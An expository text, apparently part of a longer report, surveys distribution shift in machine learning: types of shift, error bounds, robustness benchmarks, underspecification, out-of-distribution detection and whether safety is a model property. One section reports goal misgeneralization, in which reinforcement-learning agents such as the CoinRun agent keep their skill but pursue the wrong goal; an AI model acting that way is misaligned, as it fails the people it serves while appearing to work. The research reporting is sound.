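Labelling images takes time, so companies would like to use unlabelled inputs to find out what has changed, which they can do if they know that the change is label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) shows how to calculate the new proportions of the labels from a model's error rates in testing and its outputs in use. For the detector with a 99% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, if a share *π* of the images contain people, the share that set off an alarm is 0.99*π* + 0.05(1 − *π*) = 0.05 + 0.94*π*. If 5.94% of the images set off an alarm, *π* must be 1%.

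But suppose the company records only whether each image sets off an alarm, and doesn't know which type of shift has occurred. In the test, 14.4% of the images set off an alarm. In use, 594 of 10,000 do. Each type of shift gives a different explanation:

| Type of shift | Images with people | People missed | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 100 | 1 | 17% |
| Covariate shift | 419 | 11 | 69% |
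| Concept shift | 1,000 | 856 | 24% |

Under label shift, the detector's error rates stay the same. Under covariate shift, a person is still present for 69% of alarms, as in the test. In the third row, people appear as often as before, but something about them has changed and the detector now misses most of them. The record of alarms is the same in all three cases. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* also finds that, in its setting, the data alone are not enough to tell covariate shift from label shift.

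Recording the images would help with the third row, because new coats change how the images look. It would not help if only the right answers changed. With the faster vehicle, the distance readings are the same as before, so no number of them would show that 1.5 metres is now too close. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a geometric example in which the right rule could depend on either the horizontal or the vertical position of a point, and no amount of labelled training data and unlabelled new data can show which.

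*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a general version of this. Without restrictions on the model, nobody can determine its accuracy in use unless the training distribution, the new inputs and some assumption about the shift together leave only one possible *Q*(*Y* ∣ *X*). As *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, more unlabelled data give a more precise estimate of *Q*(*X*) but can't show which of the remaining possibilities is true. Guarantees under covariate or label shift are consistent with this, because assuming either kind of shift excludes many possibilities in advance. Evidence for the assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as a maintenance log entry about the new speed.

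Recent research has looked for assumptions that exclude less. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) lets the proportions of the answers change differently for different values of chosen features, for instance if people become rarer by day but not at night. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, analyses shifts in which

*Q*(*x*, *y*) / *P*(*x*, *y*) = *u*(*x*) *v*(*y*)

so that one factor depends only on the input and the other only on the answer. Such a shift is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, as when a warehouse first becomes quieter and then darker. But if only the new inputs are known, this assumption alone still doesn't determine the shift. Tasche also assumes that everything that happens in use was possible in training, which excludes the robot dog.

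### A bound on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a well-known limit on how badly a model can do after a shift. It doesn't assume that the right answers stay the same. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every model in a given family satisfies

*e*′ ≤ *e* + ½*d* + 4√[(2*v* log(2*m*) + log(2/*δ*)) / *m*] + *λ*

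Here *e*′ is the model's error rate in the new domain and *e* its error rate in the training domain. The other terms are:

- *d* measures how different the inputs are. For any two models in the family, one can compare how often they disagree in each domain. The largest difference between those two disagreement rates, over all pairs of models, is ½*d*. Estimating it takes *m* unlabelled inputs from each domain.
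- The square root allows for the limited size of these samples. In it, *v* is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible combination of answers.
- *λ* is the lowest total error, adding both domains together, that any single model in the family achieves. It is large if no model works well in both.

The change in the light shows how loose the bound can be, even with unlimited unlabelled data. This example uses only images that contain people, so the error rate is the miss rate. Suppose the family includes a model that always reports a person and one that reports a person only in good light. They disagree on all dim images, which are 10% of the images in training and 50% in use, so ½*d* is 40 percentage points. The first model never misses anyone, so *λ* is zero. The bound is then 1.3% + 40% = 41.3%, although the true miss rate is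 2.5%. The bound is so high because it must also hold for a model that fails completely in dim light, where the detector does much better.

With real data, the square-root term is often a bigger problem. Ben-David and colleagues tested classifiers that judge whether Amazon reviews are positive or negative. The VC dimension was 1,601, and they had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews for each type of product. With 5,000 reviews and *δ* = 5%, the square-root term is about 9.7, or an error rate of 970%. Reducing it to 5 percentage points would take about 420 million reviews for each type of product. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that they had far too little data for meaningful numbers, and they leave the term out of their approximation.

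The remaining terms are hard to obtain too. Calculating *d* exactly is intractable for these classifiers, and the paper's substitute gives a lower limit on *d*, while the bound requires an upper limit. Estimating *λ* requires labels from the new domain, and a company with enough of them could measure *e*′ directly. Leaving *λ* out is risky because, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), a low training error and a small *d* do not guarantee good performance. Even knowing that *λ* is zero may not help much. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) shows that a tighter version of the bound then reduces to *e*′ ≤ *e* + |*e*′ − *e*|, which is true of any two numbers.

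The theory is more useful for deciding what data to collect. For a case similar to the reviews, it implies that developers with more than about 3,130 labelled examples from the new domain should ignore the old training data, however much of it they have. In the experiments, error also rose with the distance between the domains, as the theory suggests.

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) derives a much tighter bound from unlabelled data. The method trains a second classifier to disagree with the first, and its bounds were valid across a wide range of benchmarks. They are only "almost" provable because no method that uses only the inputs could detect that the vehicle had become faster.

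### Tracing a shift to its cause

The formulas describe what has changed in the data, but different causes can produce the same change. Barboza and colleagues therefore classify shifts with a structural causal model, a set of equations that each calculate one variable from its direct causes and some random noise. They distinguish five types, for which the warehouse examples here are invented:

| Type | What changes | Example |
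|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | A variable with no causes in the model | Winter brings more hours of darkness |
| Endogenous | How a variable depends on its causes | A yellowing lens alters the image of the same scene |
| Target | How the right answer depends on its causes | A faster vehicle needs more distance |
| Confounder | A common cause of an input and the answer | More night shifts, with dimmer light and fewer people |
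| Structural | Which variables affect which | New lamps switch on only when somebody is near |

A confounder can mislead a model even when the mechanism that produces the answer stays the same. In the paper's medical example, patients with severe disease are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If severe cases become more common, the observed link between treatment and recovery can change, even though the treatment works as before at each level of severity. If nobody recorded severity, researchers can't tell from the data alone that the treatment's effect is unchanged.

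The cause of a shift determines the remedy. Dim winter light passes with the season, while a yellowed lens has to be replaced. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) describes a method that swaps old and new mechanisms to estimate how much each contributed. Suppose the share of dim light rises from 10% to 50% while a yellowed lens raises the miss rate in dim light from 4% to 6%, and the miss rate in bright light stays at 1%. The overall miss rate then rises from 1.3% to 3.5%. The new lighting alone would have added 1.2 percentage points and the lens alone 0.2. The other 0.8 arises only because both changes happened together.

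Such an analysis requires a correct causal model, and even that may not be enough. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) points out that two different interventions can produce the same shift from one distribution to another. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that, for systems that learn by acting, calling conditions "out-of-distribution" does not specify whether the starting position, the sensors, the effects of actions or the rewards have changed. For a vehicle, these changes could be a new loading dock, a new camera, a wet floor and a bonus for faster deliveries.

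### A shift and robustness to it

A shift is a relation between two distributions, and it can exist without any particular model. The share of good light in a building can fall from 90% to 50% whether or not anyone has installed a detector. Robustness is a property of a system, so two systems can differ in their robustness to the same shift. The original detector's miss rate rises from 1.3% to 2.5%, while the rival's stays at 10% because it misses 10% of people in any light.

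The developers influence the pair because they choose the training data. If they retrain the detector on images half of which are dim, the shift disappears without any change to the building. But the new network might still miss 4% of people in dim light, so the absence of a shift doesn't make a system good.

Testing a detector can show how much its miss rate rises when the share of dim light goes from 10% to 50%, but it cannot establish how much dim light a building will have.

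## What distribution shift does to performance and how it is detected

A shift can greatly reduce a model's accuracy even when people have tried to avoid one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took pictures from Flickr that were uploaded in a similar period to the originals and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Every model they tested did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

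Chance can't explain a drop of this size, because 10,000 new ImageNet images give a margin of error of about 1 point. A more popular suspicion was that researchers had spent a decade tuning their models to the old test images. If so, the newest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead they gained more. On ImageNet the relationship was roughly

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

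so 10 points of progress on the old test went with 11.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures from their pool of candidates, the original accuracies came back almost exactly. A decision about which correctly labelled photographs to keep was therefore worth about ten points.

### Corrupted images and field data

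Other researchers create the shift on purpose. For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and pixelation, to ImageNet pictures at five strengths each. To score a model on one kind, they add up its error rates at the five strengths and express the sum as a percentage of AlexNet's. The average over all 15 kinds is therefore 100 for AlexNet, and was 76.7 for ResNet-50 in 2019. A small network called SqueezeNet scored worse than AlexNet, at 104.4, even though it made fewer errors on clean images (41.8% against 43.5%).

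Programmed snow is easy to reproduce, but it may not resemble the changes that a system meets in use. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, therefore assembled ten data sets with shifts from real applications. Six of them are:

| Data set | Task | What the shifted score covers | Without shift | With shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Find tumours in tissue images | A new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
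| iWildCam | Name animals in photos | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| GlobalWheat | Find wheat heads | New fields | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| FMoW | Classify land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| CivilComments | Recognize toxic comments | Worst-served group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Py150 | Complete computer code | New code collections | 75.4% | 67.9% |

The iWildCam figures are F1 scores out of 100, which account for both misses and false alarms and give each species equal weight. The CivilComments row compares average performance over everyone with performance on the worst group, so it shows a gap between groups more than a change between two places.

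Measuring the effect of a shift requires separating it from differences in how hard the test data is. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to tell apart, so a detector would do worse there even if it had trained on images from those regions. Where they could, Koh and colleagues therefore kept the test images the same and compared two training sets, one with some data from the new places and one without. The wheat figures come from such a comparison, so most of the 13.7 points should be due to the shift.

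The table does not show how often shifts lower performance, because Koh and colleagues picked data sets with large drops. They also tried several where a real shift lowered performance only slightly, including object recognition from cars in different locations and the rating of Amazon reviews across product categories. Moving the person detector to a new building might therefore lower its score by 20 points or hardly at all.

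Training methods designed to withstand shifts helped less than researchers had hoped. Koh and colleagues tried three, and all three did worse than ordinary training on Camelyon17. The clear exception was CivilComments, where a method that concentrates on the worst group raised that group's accuracy from 56% to 70%. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) likewise reports that carefully run ordinary training matched the best specialized methods on seven data sets.

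A recent experiment on text suggests that average scores can hide how much a model depends on a misleading cue. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a misleading cue involving actors went with the right label during training. Ordinary training scored 87.0% when the cue pointed to the right label, 75.9% without the cue and 57.4% when it pointed to the wrong one. Invariant risk minimization scored 72.6%, 71.6% and 67.1% in the same three conditions. Its average is about 3 points lower, but it depends much less on the cue. If every text contains the cue, invariant risk minimization is the better choice once the cue misleads in more than about 60% of cases, but how often the cue misleads cannot be determined from the model.

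### Accuracy on a line

The straight line that Recht and colleagues found is common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted each one's accuracy before a shift against its accuracy after it. They stretched both axes so that the step from 98% to 99% is longer than the step from 50% to 51%. On these axes, a straight line explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy after the shift for 1,060 CIFAR-10 models tested on another re-collected test set, and 98.4% for the satellite images. More training data, longer training or different settings moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

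Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this might happen. Inputs from two equally common classes form two round clouds, and the shift moves the clouds closer together, widens them, or pushes them in a random direction. If accuracy is expressed as a number of standard deviations, the shift multiplies it by a nearly constant factor. With a factor of 0.7, a classifier at 2 standard deviations (97.7% accuracy) drops to 1.4 (91.9%), and one at 1 (84.1%) drops to 0.7 (75.8%), so the better classifier stays better and loses less accuracy. The result holds only if the direction of the push is unrelated to the classifier, so it does not cover an attacker who knows the classifier.

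The tissue images are a serious exception. Among models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%. Random pixel noise also broke the pattern on CIFAR-10, where the line explained only 44% of the variation. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, the line explained 93%, as their theoretical model predicts.

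Later work found that the line can even slope downwards. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) showed that on some real data, models with higher accuracy before the shift had lower accuracy after it. Researchers who choose models by their ordinary test score will then discard the ones that are most accurate after the shift. According to *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024), noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. The line is useful for shifts on which somebody has already measured many models, but for a new warehouse, an engineer doesn't know in advance whether there is a line or which way it slopes.

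### Effective robustness

If better models do better everywhere, a high score after a shift may only show that a model is good in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed subtracting this effect. They define a model's effective robustness as

*ρ*(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − *β*(acc₁(*f*))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy after the shift, and *β* is the accuracy that the line of ordinary models predicts. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. On the ImageNet line above, the predictions are 68.6% and 79.7%. The first model's effective robustness is +6.4 points and the second's is −3.7, although the second is more accurate on both tests.

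Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Robustness to changes made to images by software often transferred little or not at all to natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied data improved robustness to several natural shifts, and the gains were small. One network trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5 points on the re-collected ImageNet test, while another trained on 300 million pictures from Google lost 0.2 points.

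A model with a positive *ρ* can still be less accurate after the shift than one with ordinary training. Networks trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with neighbouring video frames. But ResNet-50 networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate after the shift than those with ordinary training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report this difference in accuracy, which they call relative robustness.

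A weakness of the baseline *β* is that it assumes the standard test matches every model's training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on captioned photos from the YFCC collection. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, and the ImageNet models looked more robust when the standard test was made from YFCC photos. Each group looked more robust when it did badly on the standard test, because a low acc₁ lowers the accuracy that *β* predicts under shift.

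Shi and colleagues suggest predicting acc₂, the accuracy on the shifted test, from both standard tests. In another comparison, between models trained on ImageNet and models trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced the ImageNet models' apparent advantage on one shifted test from 3.9 points to 0.6. The choice of reference test may therefore explain much of the remarkable robustness that some earlier reports found in models that learn from web images and captions.

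Effective robustness compares models with each other, so it can't show whether a detector is good enough for a particular use. A company with a single detector also lacks the comparable models needed to fit the line against which effective robustness is measured.

### Equal on the usual test, different under shift

Two networks can perform almost identically on the usual test and still differ under a shift. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which model it returns depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training.

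Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects *β* others a day at first and stays infectious for *D* days, so early infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*. (This *β* is unrelated to the baseline above.) The rate is 0.3 a day both when *β* = 0.5 and *D* = 5 and when *β* = 0.4 and *D* = 10. Both pairs fit early case counts equally well, but infections peak at about 23% of the population with the first pair and about 40% with the second. More early data would not help tell them apart, because early growth depends only on *β* − 1/*D*.

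The same thing happens with neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seeds. On ImageNet, accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. The small differences in ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which network would be more accurate on the pixelated images.

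They found similar variation among ten versions of a system that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. The versions' performance differed more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test. One hundred versions of language software built on the model BERT rated sentence similarity about equally well. But they differed in how closely their associations of jobs with men or women matched actual employment figures, with correlations ranging from 0.3 to 0.7.

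These results are mostly compatible with the line that Miller and colleagues found. That line can be used to rank models whose ordinary accuracies are far apart, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compare models whose ordinary accuracies are the same. The spread also depends on the shift. On brightened images, the 50 networks varied by only 0.3 points.

In underspecification, a good solution does just as well on the usual test as worse ones, but nothing in the training data favours it. A misleading cue that improves the training score is a different problem. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around suspicious moles, and a network that uses the marks scores better on such photographs. Identically trained networks should then all learn to rely on the marks.

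The usual test therefore cannot certify robustness to a shift, however many images it contains. If the company retrains its person detector with the same data and settings and again measures 1% and 4%, the new copy may still behave differently in fog, so it needs its own fog test.

### Losing the skill or pursuing the wrong goal

The shifts described so far make models worse at their task. A system that learns to act can also keep its skill but use it to pursue a different goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal misgeneralization and demonstrate it in video games. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward.

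In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. The software-generated training levels varied greatly, but the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

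The researchers counted two kinds of failure separately. It was a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and a goal failure if it reached the end without the coin. An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some by accident, so they also calculated how often the agent would miss an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the visible coin slightly less often than that. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the training on 100,000 levels, suggests that such a small advantage may come only from skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

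Training had given the agent no reason to prefer the coin, since "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in every level. When the coin was randomly placed in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels also solved the problem, even for coins placed elsewhere. But there is no general rule for how much variety is enough. In a maze game where a mouse had to find cheese, the agent kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area in training.

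Words such as "goal" describe the agent's behaviour here and need not imply that it wants anything. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition requires that the reward after the shift is low, and that assuming the agent pursues some reward explains its actions better than assuming it follows an arbitrary fixed policy. Several goals may fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent could have been heading for the wall or simply going right, and further experiments were needed before the evidence favoured "go right".

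The two failures call for different tests. Suppose a warehouse robot learns to deliver boxes to a drop-off point that is always beside the charging station. The company then moves the drop-off point. If the robot has lost its skill, it bumps into shelves or stands still, and the staff will notice. If it has instead learned to go to the charging station, it drives smoothly and stops for people but leaves every box in the wrong place, and a record of collisions and stoppages would not reveal the failure. Langosco and colleagues argue that this second failure may be more dangerous, because a capable agent can do more damage than an incompetent one. The person detector only outputs detections, so only the loss of skill applies to it.

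### Old benchmarks and models trained on the web

A benchmark for distribution shift works only if its images are unlike the training data. This was easy to ensure when models were trained on the clean photographs of ImageNet, but it is much harder for models trained on billions of web pages, which contain many blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched a large collection of web images and easily found pictures like those in ImageNet-C. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean either that a model copes with new conditions or that it was trained on similar images.

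Li and colleagues designed six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, the new test is about 70 from the web images, while ImageNet-C is about 40 from them. They tested 58 models, including many with web-scale training, and 19 people in a laboratory. One large network identified 99.8% of clean pictures but only 45.2% of mosaics and 24.6% of pictures with stickers. After training on these distortions, it identified 80.6% and 67.4%, so the distorted pictures still contained enough information to identify most of them.

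The best models nevertheless matched or beat the best human on most of the distortions, though people had been far ahead a few years earlier. This is good evidence of progress, because the models had probably never seen anything similar. It is weaker evidence about how models will perform in warehouses, where images aren't expected to look like mosaics. Models and people also made different mistakes, so a manager can't guess from human experience which pictures a model will get wrong.

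Benchmarks that test whether models recognize the same objects in photographs, sketches and paintings have the same problem. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that these styles are not well separated and that the benchmarks are too easy for CLIP, a widely used model trained on images and captions, perhaps because its training data included them.

Performance still drops in newer tests. In *OODBench* (2026), every large vision-language model tested (a model that takes both images and text) scored significantly lower on the benchmark's OOD-H images than on ordinary ones. The benchmark uses other models to decide which images count as shifted, so it may partly select images that are difficult for all such models. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also finds a consistent drop in general-purpose models for tables of data.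 The drop was largest when a model that predicts lead exposure in children was applied to a different social group, and smallest when a model about voting was applied to a different region. Models trained on real tables tended to score higher after a shift, but their performance did not drop by less.

Further training can help models handle misleading cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained two vision-language models on many types of misleading cue and tested them on other types. The more types they were trained on, the better they did on new ones. But their accuracy on ordinary images fell, perhaps because they had learned a new shortcut, such as avoiding the obvious answer.

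Testing on unseen data is even harder with language models, because developers seldom publish the training text. A tester who finds no drop in performance on an old set of questions can't tell whether the model handles distribution shift or was trained on those questions. New questions avoid this problem at first, but once they are online, later models may be trained on them.

### Watching for a change over time

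Companies can't prevent every shift, so they also try to detect shifts when they happen. One approach compares recent inputs with a reference sample, such as the images from the acceptance test. Suppose 10% of the reference images are dim. If half of the next 200 independent images are dim, the change is obvious. A rise from 10% to 12% is harder to detect. A test with a 5% false alarm rate needs about 1,900 independent images for an 80% chance of detecting it.

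A test like this, run once a day, gives about 18 false alarms a year. If the company monitors 20 unrelated attributes this way, it gets at least one false alarm on 64% of days. Staff would soon ignore the alarms, so the company has to require stronger evidence before each test raises one and accept that it will notice real changes later.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because they reveal shifts that barely affect performance. At ten images a second, a camera produces 864,000 images a day. If they were independent, a rise in dim images from 10% to 10.1% would be clearly detectable, although it would raise the detector's overall miss rate by only 0.003 percentage points. It is better to base the alarm on how much the shift raises the miss rate. If dim light raises the miss rate by 3 points and the company can accept an overall rise of 0.3 points, the alarm should sound when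 the share of dim images has grown by 10 points. Setting this limit requires knowing the detector's miss rate in each light and how many misses the warehouse can accept.

Even a perfect comparison of inputs cannot detect changes that affect only the correct answers, as with the faster vehicle. Some methods try to predict a model's new accuracy from unlabelled inputs. *ODP-Bench* (2025) criticizes earlier tests of these methods for seldom including changes of camera location, background or demographic group. In one of its data sets, most of the blond people in the training data are women, while most of those in the test data are men. A method's good record on artificially blurred images would give little assurance to a company that moves its cameras to another building.

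### Flagging single inputs

A vehicle can't wait a day to detect a change in its surroundings, so out-of-distribution detectors score each input by how unfamiliar it is and flag those that score above a threshold. The simplest score is the model's lack of confidence, but models can be very confident about images unlike any in their training data.

Disagreement between networks is another signal of distribution shift. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, pairs of ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, and on 24.5% of ordinary pictures of the same classes. A rule that flagged every disagreement would therefore catch about half of the unusual pictures but also flag about a quarter of the ordinary ones. Pairs of larger networks trained on more data disagreed on 25% of the unusual pictures and 9%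 of the ordinary ones.

Researchers usually report two measures. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. That threshold wrongly flags the other 5% of familiar inputs. At ten images a second, this means a false flag every two seconds on average, too often for a vehicle to stop each time. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 90% of these, fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. Requiring several flags in a row would reduce the false stops but delay the necessary ones.

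Results also depend on which unfamiliar inputs the testers choose. Street numbers are easy to tell apart from photographs of birds. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a harder test, in which a network that sorts land birds from water birds receives pictures of land or water with no bird. If the network relies on the background, the detector may wrongly accept a picture of an empty lake as familiar. The same could happen in the warehouse if the network had learned to look for yellow vests and received a picture of a vest on a hook.

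Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also different from detecting errors. If the training data contained many dim images, the detector's misses in dim light could all occur on familiar images, in which case even a perfect flag for unfamiliar images would prevent none of them.

Detection also has theoretical limits, because a detector learns from familiar inputs but has to recognize any kind of unfamiliar input. If the two kinds overlap, so that the same image could come from either, no rule can sort them perfectly. Even without overlap, a detector that accepts anything beyond its training images can fail on a new class that lies entirely within the region it accepts. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends work from 2022, study when an algorithm is guaranteed to get close to the best possible detector given enough data. They prove a necessary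 condition for this and show that in several settings no algorithm can succeed. They add that some of the assumptions behind these impossibility results may not hold in practice.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find this theory too pessimistic, given that detectors work reasonably well in use. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount can differ from case to case. They show that several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, and they give algorithms for the cases that can be learned. But the weaker guarantee is less useful to an engineer, who may not be able to tell whether 10,000 images are enough for a particular warehouse.

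## Whether a property defined without an application can support a safety claim

A company can measure its detector's miss rates, prove a few local guarantees and watch for shifts in the data without knowing who will buy the detector. Researchers disagree about what such results contribute to safety. Some hold that only a whole system in use can be safe, so no fact about a model can establish safety by itself. Others reply that some facts about a model matter to safety wherever people use it.

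### Safety as a property of the whole system

An emergent property arises from how the parts of a system interact, so nobody can find it by examining the parts one at a time. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) counts safety among these properties and argues that, unlike reliability, it depends on context. In her example, firing a gun away from oneself in an empty desert is safe, but firing it in a crowded mall is not, even though the gun is equally reliable in both places.

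The programmers of a computer that controlled a chemical plant in England were instructed to make it sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if any fault occurred. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had gone into the reactor and the computer had begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and left the water at its low rate. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air. Every component had worked as specified, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident.

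Safety can also improve without the parts becoming more reliable. In Leveson's example, hospital tubes for oxygen and for medication have connectors that don't fit each other, so a tired nurse can't connect them wrongly.

The second half of Leveson's sentence goes too far, because a reliability figure holds only under stated conditions. A gun that works perfectly in a clean workshop may jam in desert sand, and the person detector's miss rate rises from 1% to 4% in dim light. But reliability does not depend on who gets hurt, whether the system fails or works. "Context" therefore covers both the conditions that affect performance and the consequences of the result. A general definition can account for the conditions, for example by requiring a stated domain, but it cannot specify the consequences, because they depend on the use.

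Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies Leveson's view to general-purpose AI. The paper responds to the International AI Safety Report, which defined the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that technical methods for preventing bad outputs address a model's reliability, which is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Face recognition can be accurate and still help somebody persecute a minority. Aviation can safely use AI weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

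Dobbe concludes that models "cannot be safe in isolation" and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. But Dobbe also asks engineers to set safety goals for the whole system and then translate them into requirements on the model. A requirement on a person detector, for example, has to refer to something engineers can measure, such as its miss rate in dim light. Dobbe therefore objects to starting from the model, but such measurements remain useful.

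The system's boundary also matters. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on assurance for AI, points out that a model together with its safeguards can become a component of a larger system. For example, the company that sells the detector with its camera and software treats it as a complete system, while the company that builds the vehicle treats it as a part. Leveson would also include the social and organizational parts, so the system in the warehouse would include the shift plan and the delivery targets.

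### Misuse and the context a model lacks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by considering the misuse of language models. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they argue that most safety questions make no sense without a specified context. Their main example is phishing, in which an email lures the reader to a harmful web page. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harm lies in the page, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

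The same problem arises with disinformation. Someone can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous links.

Their claim is narrower than their title suggests. The essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and bias. They also accept exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They still want experts to attack models in tests, as an early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. Measuring a model's abilities can provide that warning even if it can't establish that the model is safe.

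Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose between them. His reply is about where to act, while the main argument of the essay he was answering is about what anyone can establish from the model alone, so both can be right. Training a model to refuse certain requests may lower the risk in thousands of products, even though nobody can tell from the model whether the remaining risk in any one of them is tolerable.

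Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, applies the criticism to the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish for their own models. Under these frameworks, a company adds safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of ability. Singhal uses the usual definition of safety, freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and argues that the frameworks provide security instead. In Singhal's view, society should decide what is tolerable, but the company sets the limits itself. The limits also cover only the model, whereas risk comes from the model together with the people who deploy and use it. Singhal accepts that keeping a model away from dangerous tools can lower the risk, but not that this establishes safety.

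One of Singhal's warnings supports the other side. All copies of a model share the same weights, so a flaw in the weights reaches every deployment at once unless something downstream catches it. If 10,000 companies use the model, leaving each to discover the flaw separately is wasteful and dangerous.

### What carries over from one use to another

General properties at least provide a common vocabulary. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan et al., 2026) proposes eight dimensions, including robustness, fairness and human oversight, for assessing very different systems. Evaluators convert each test result to a band from 0 to 4. The framework sets no default weights for combining the bands, because the right weights depend on how the system is used, so evaluators declare any weights before scoring.

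It does set a few limits that apply to every use. For instance, an agent with an unsafe-action rate of 20% or more scores 0 for safety. Such a limit can help almost any buyer reject a system, but meeting it isn't enough reason to approve one. An agent with a rate of 19% avoids the automatic 0, but hardly anyone would accept that rate in an agent that drives a forklift.

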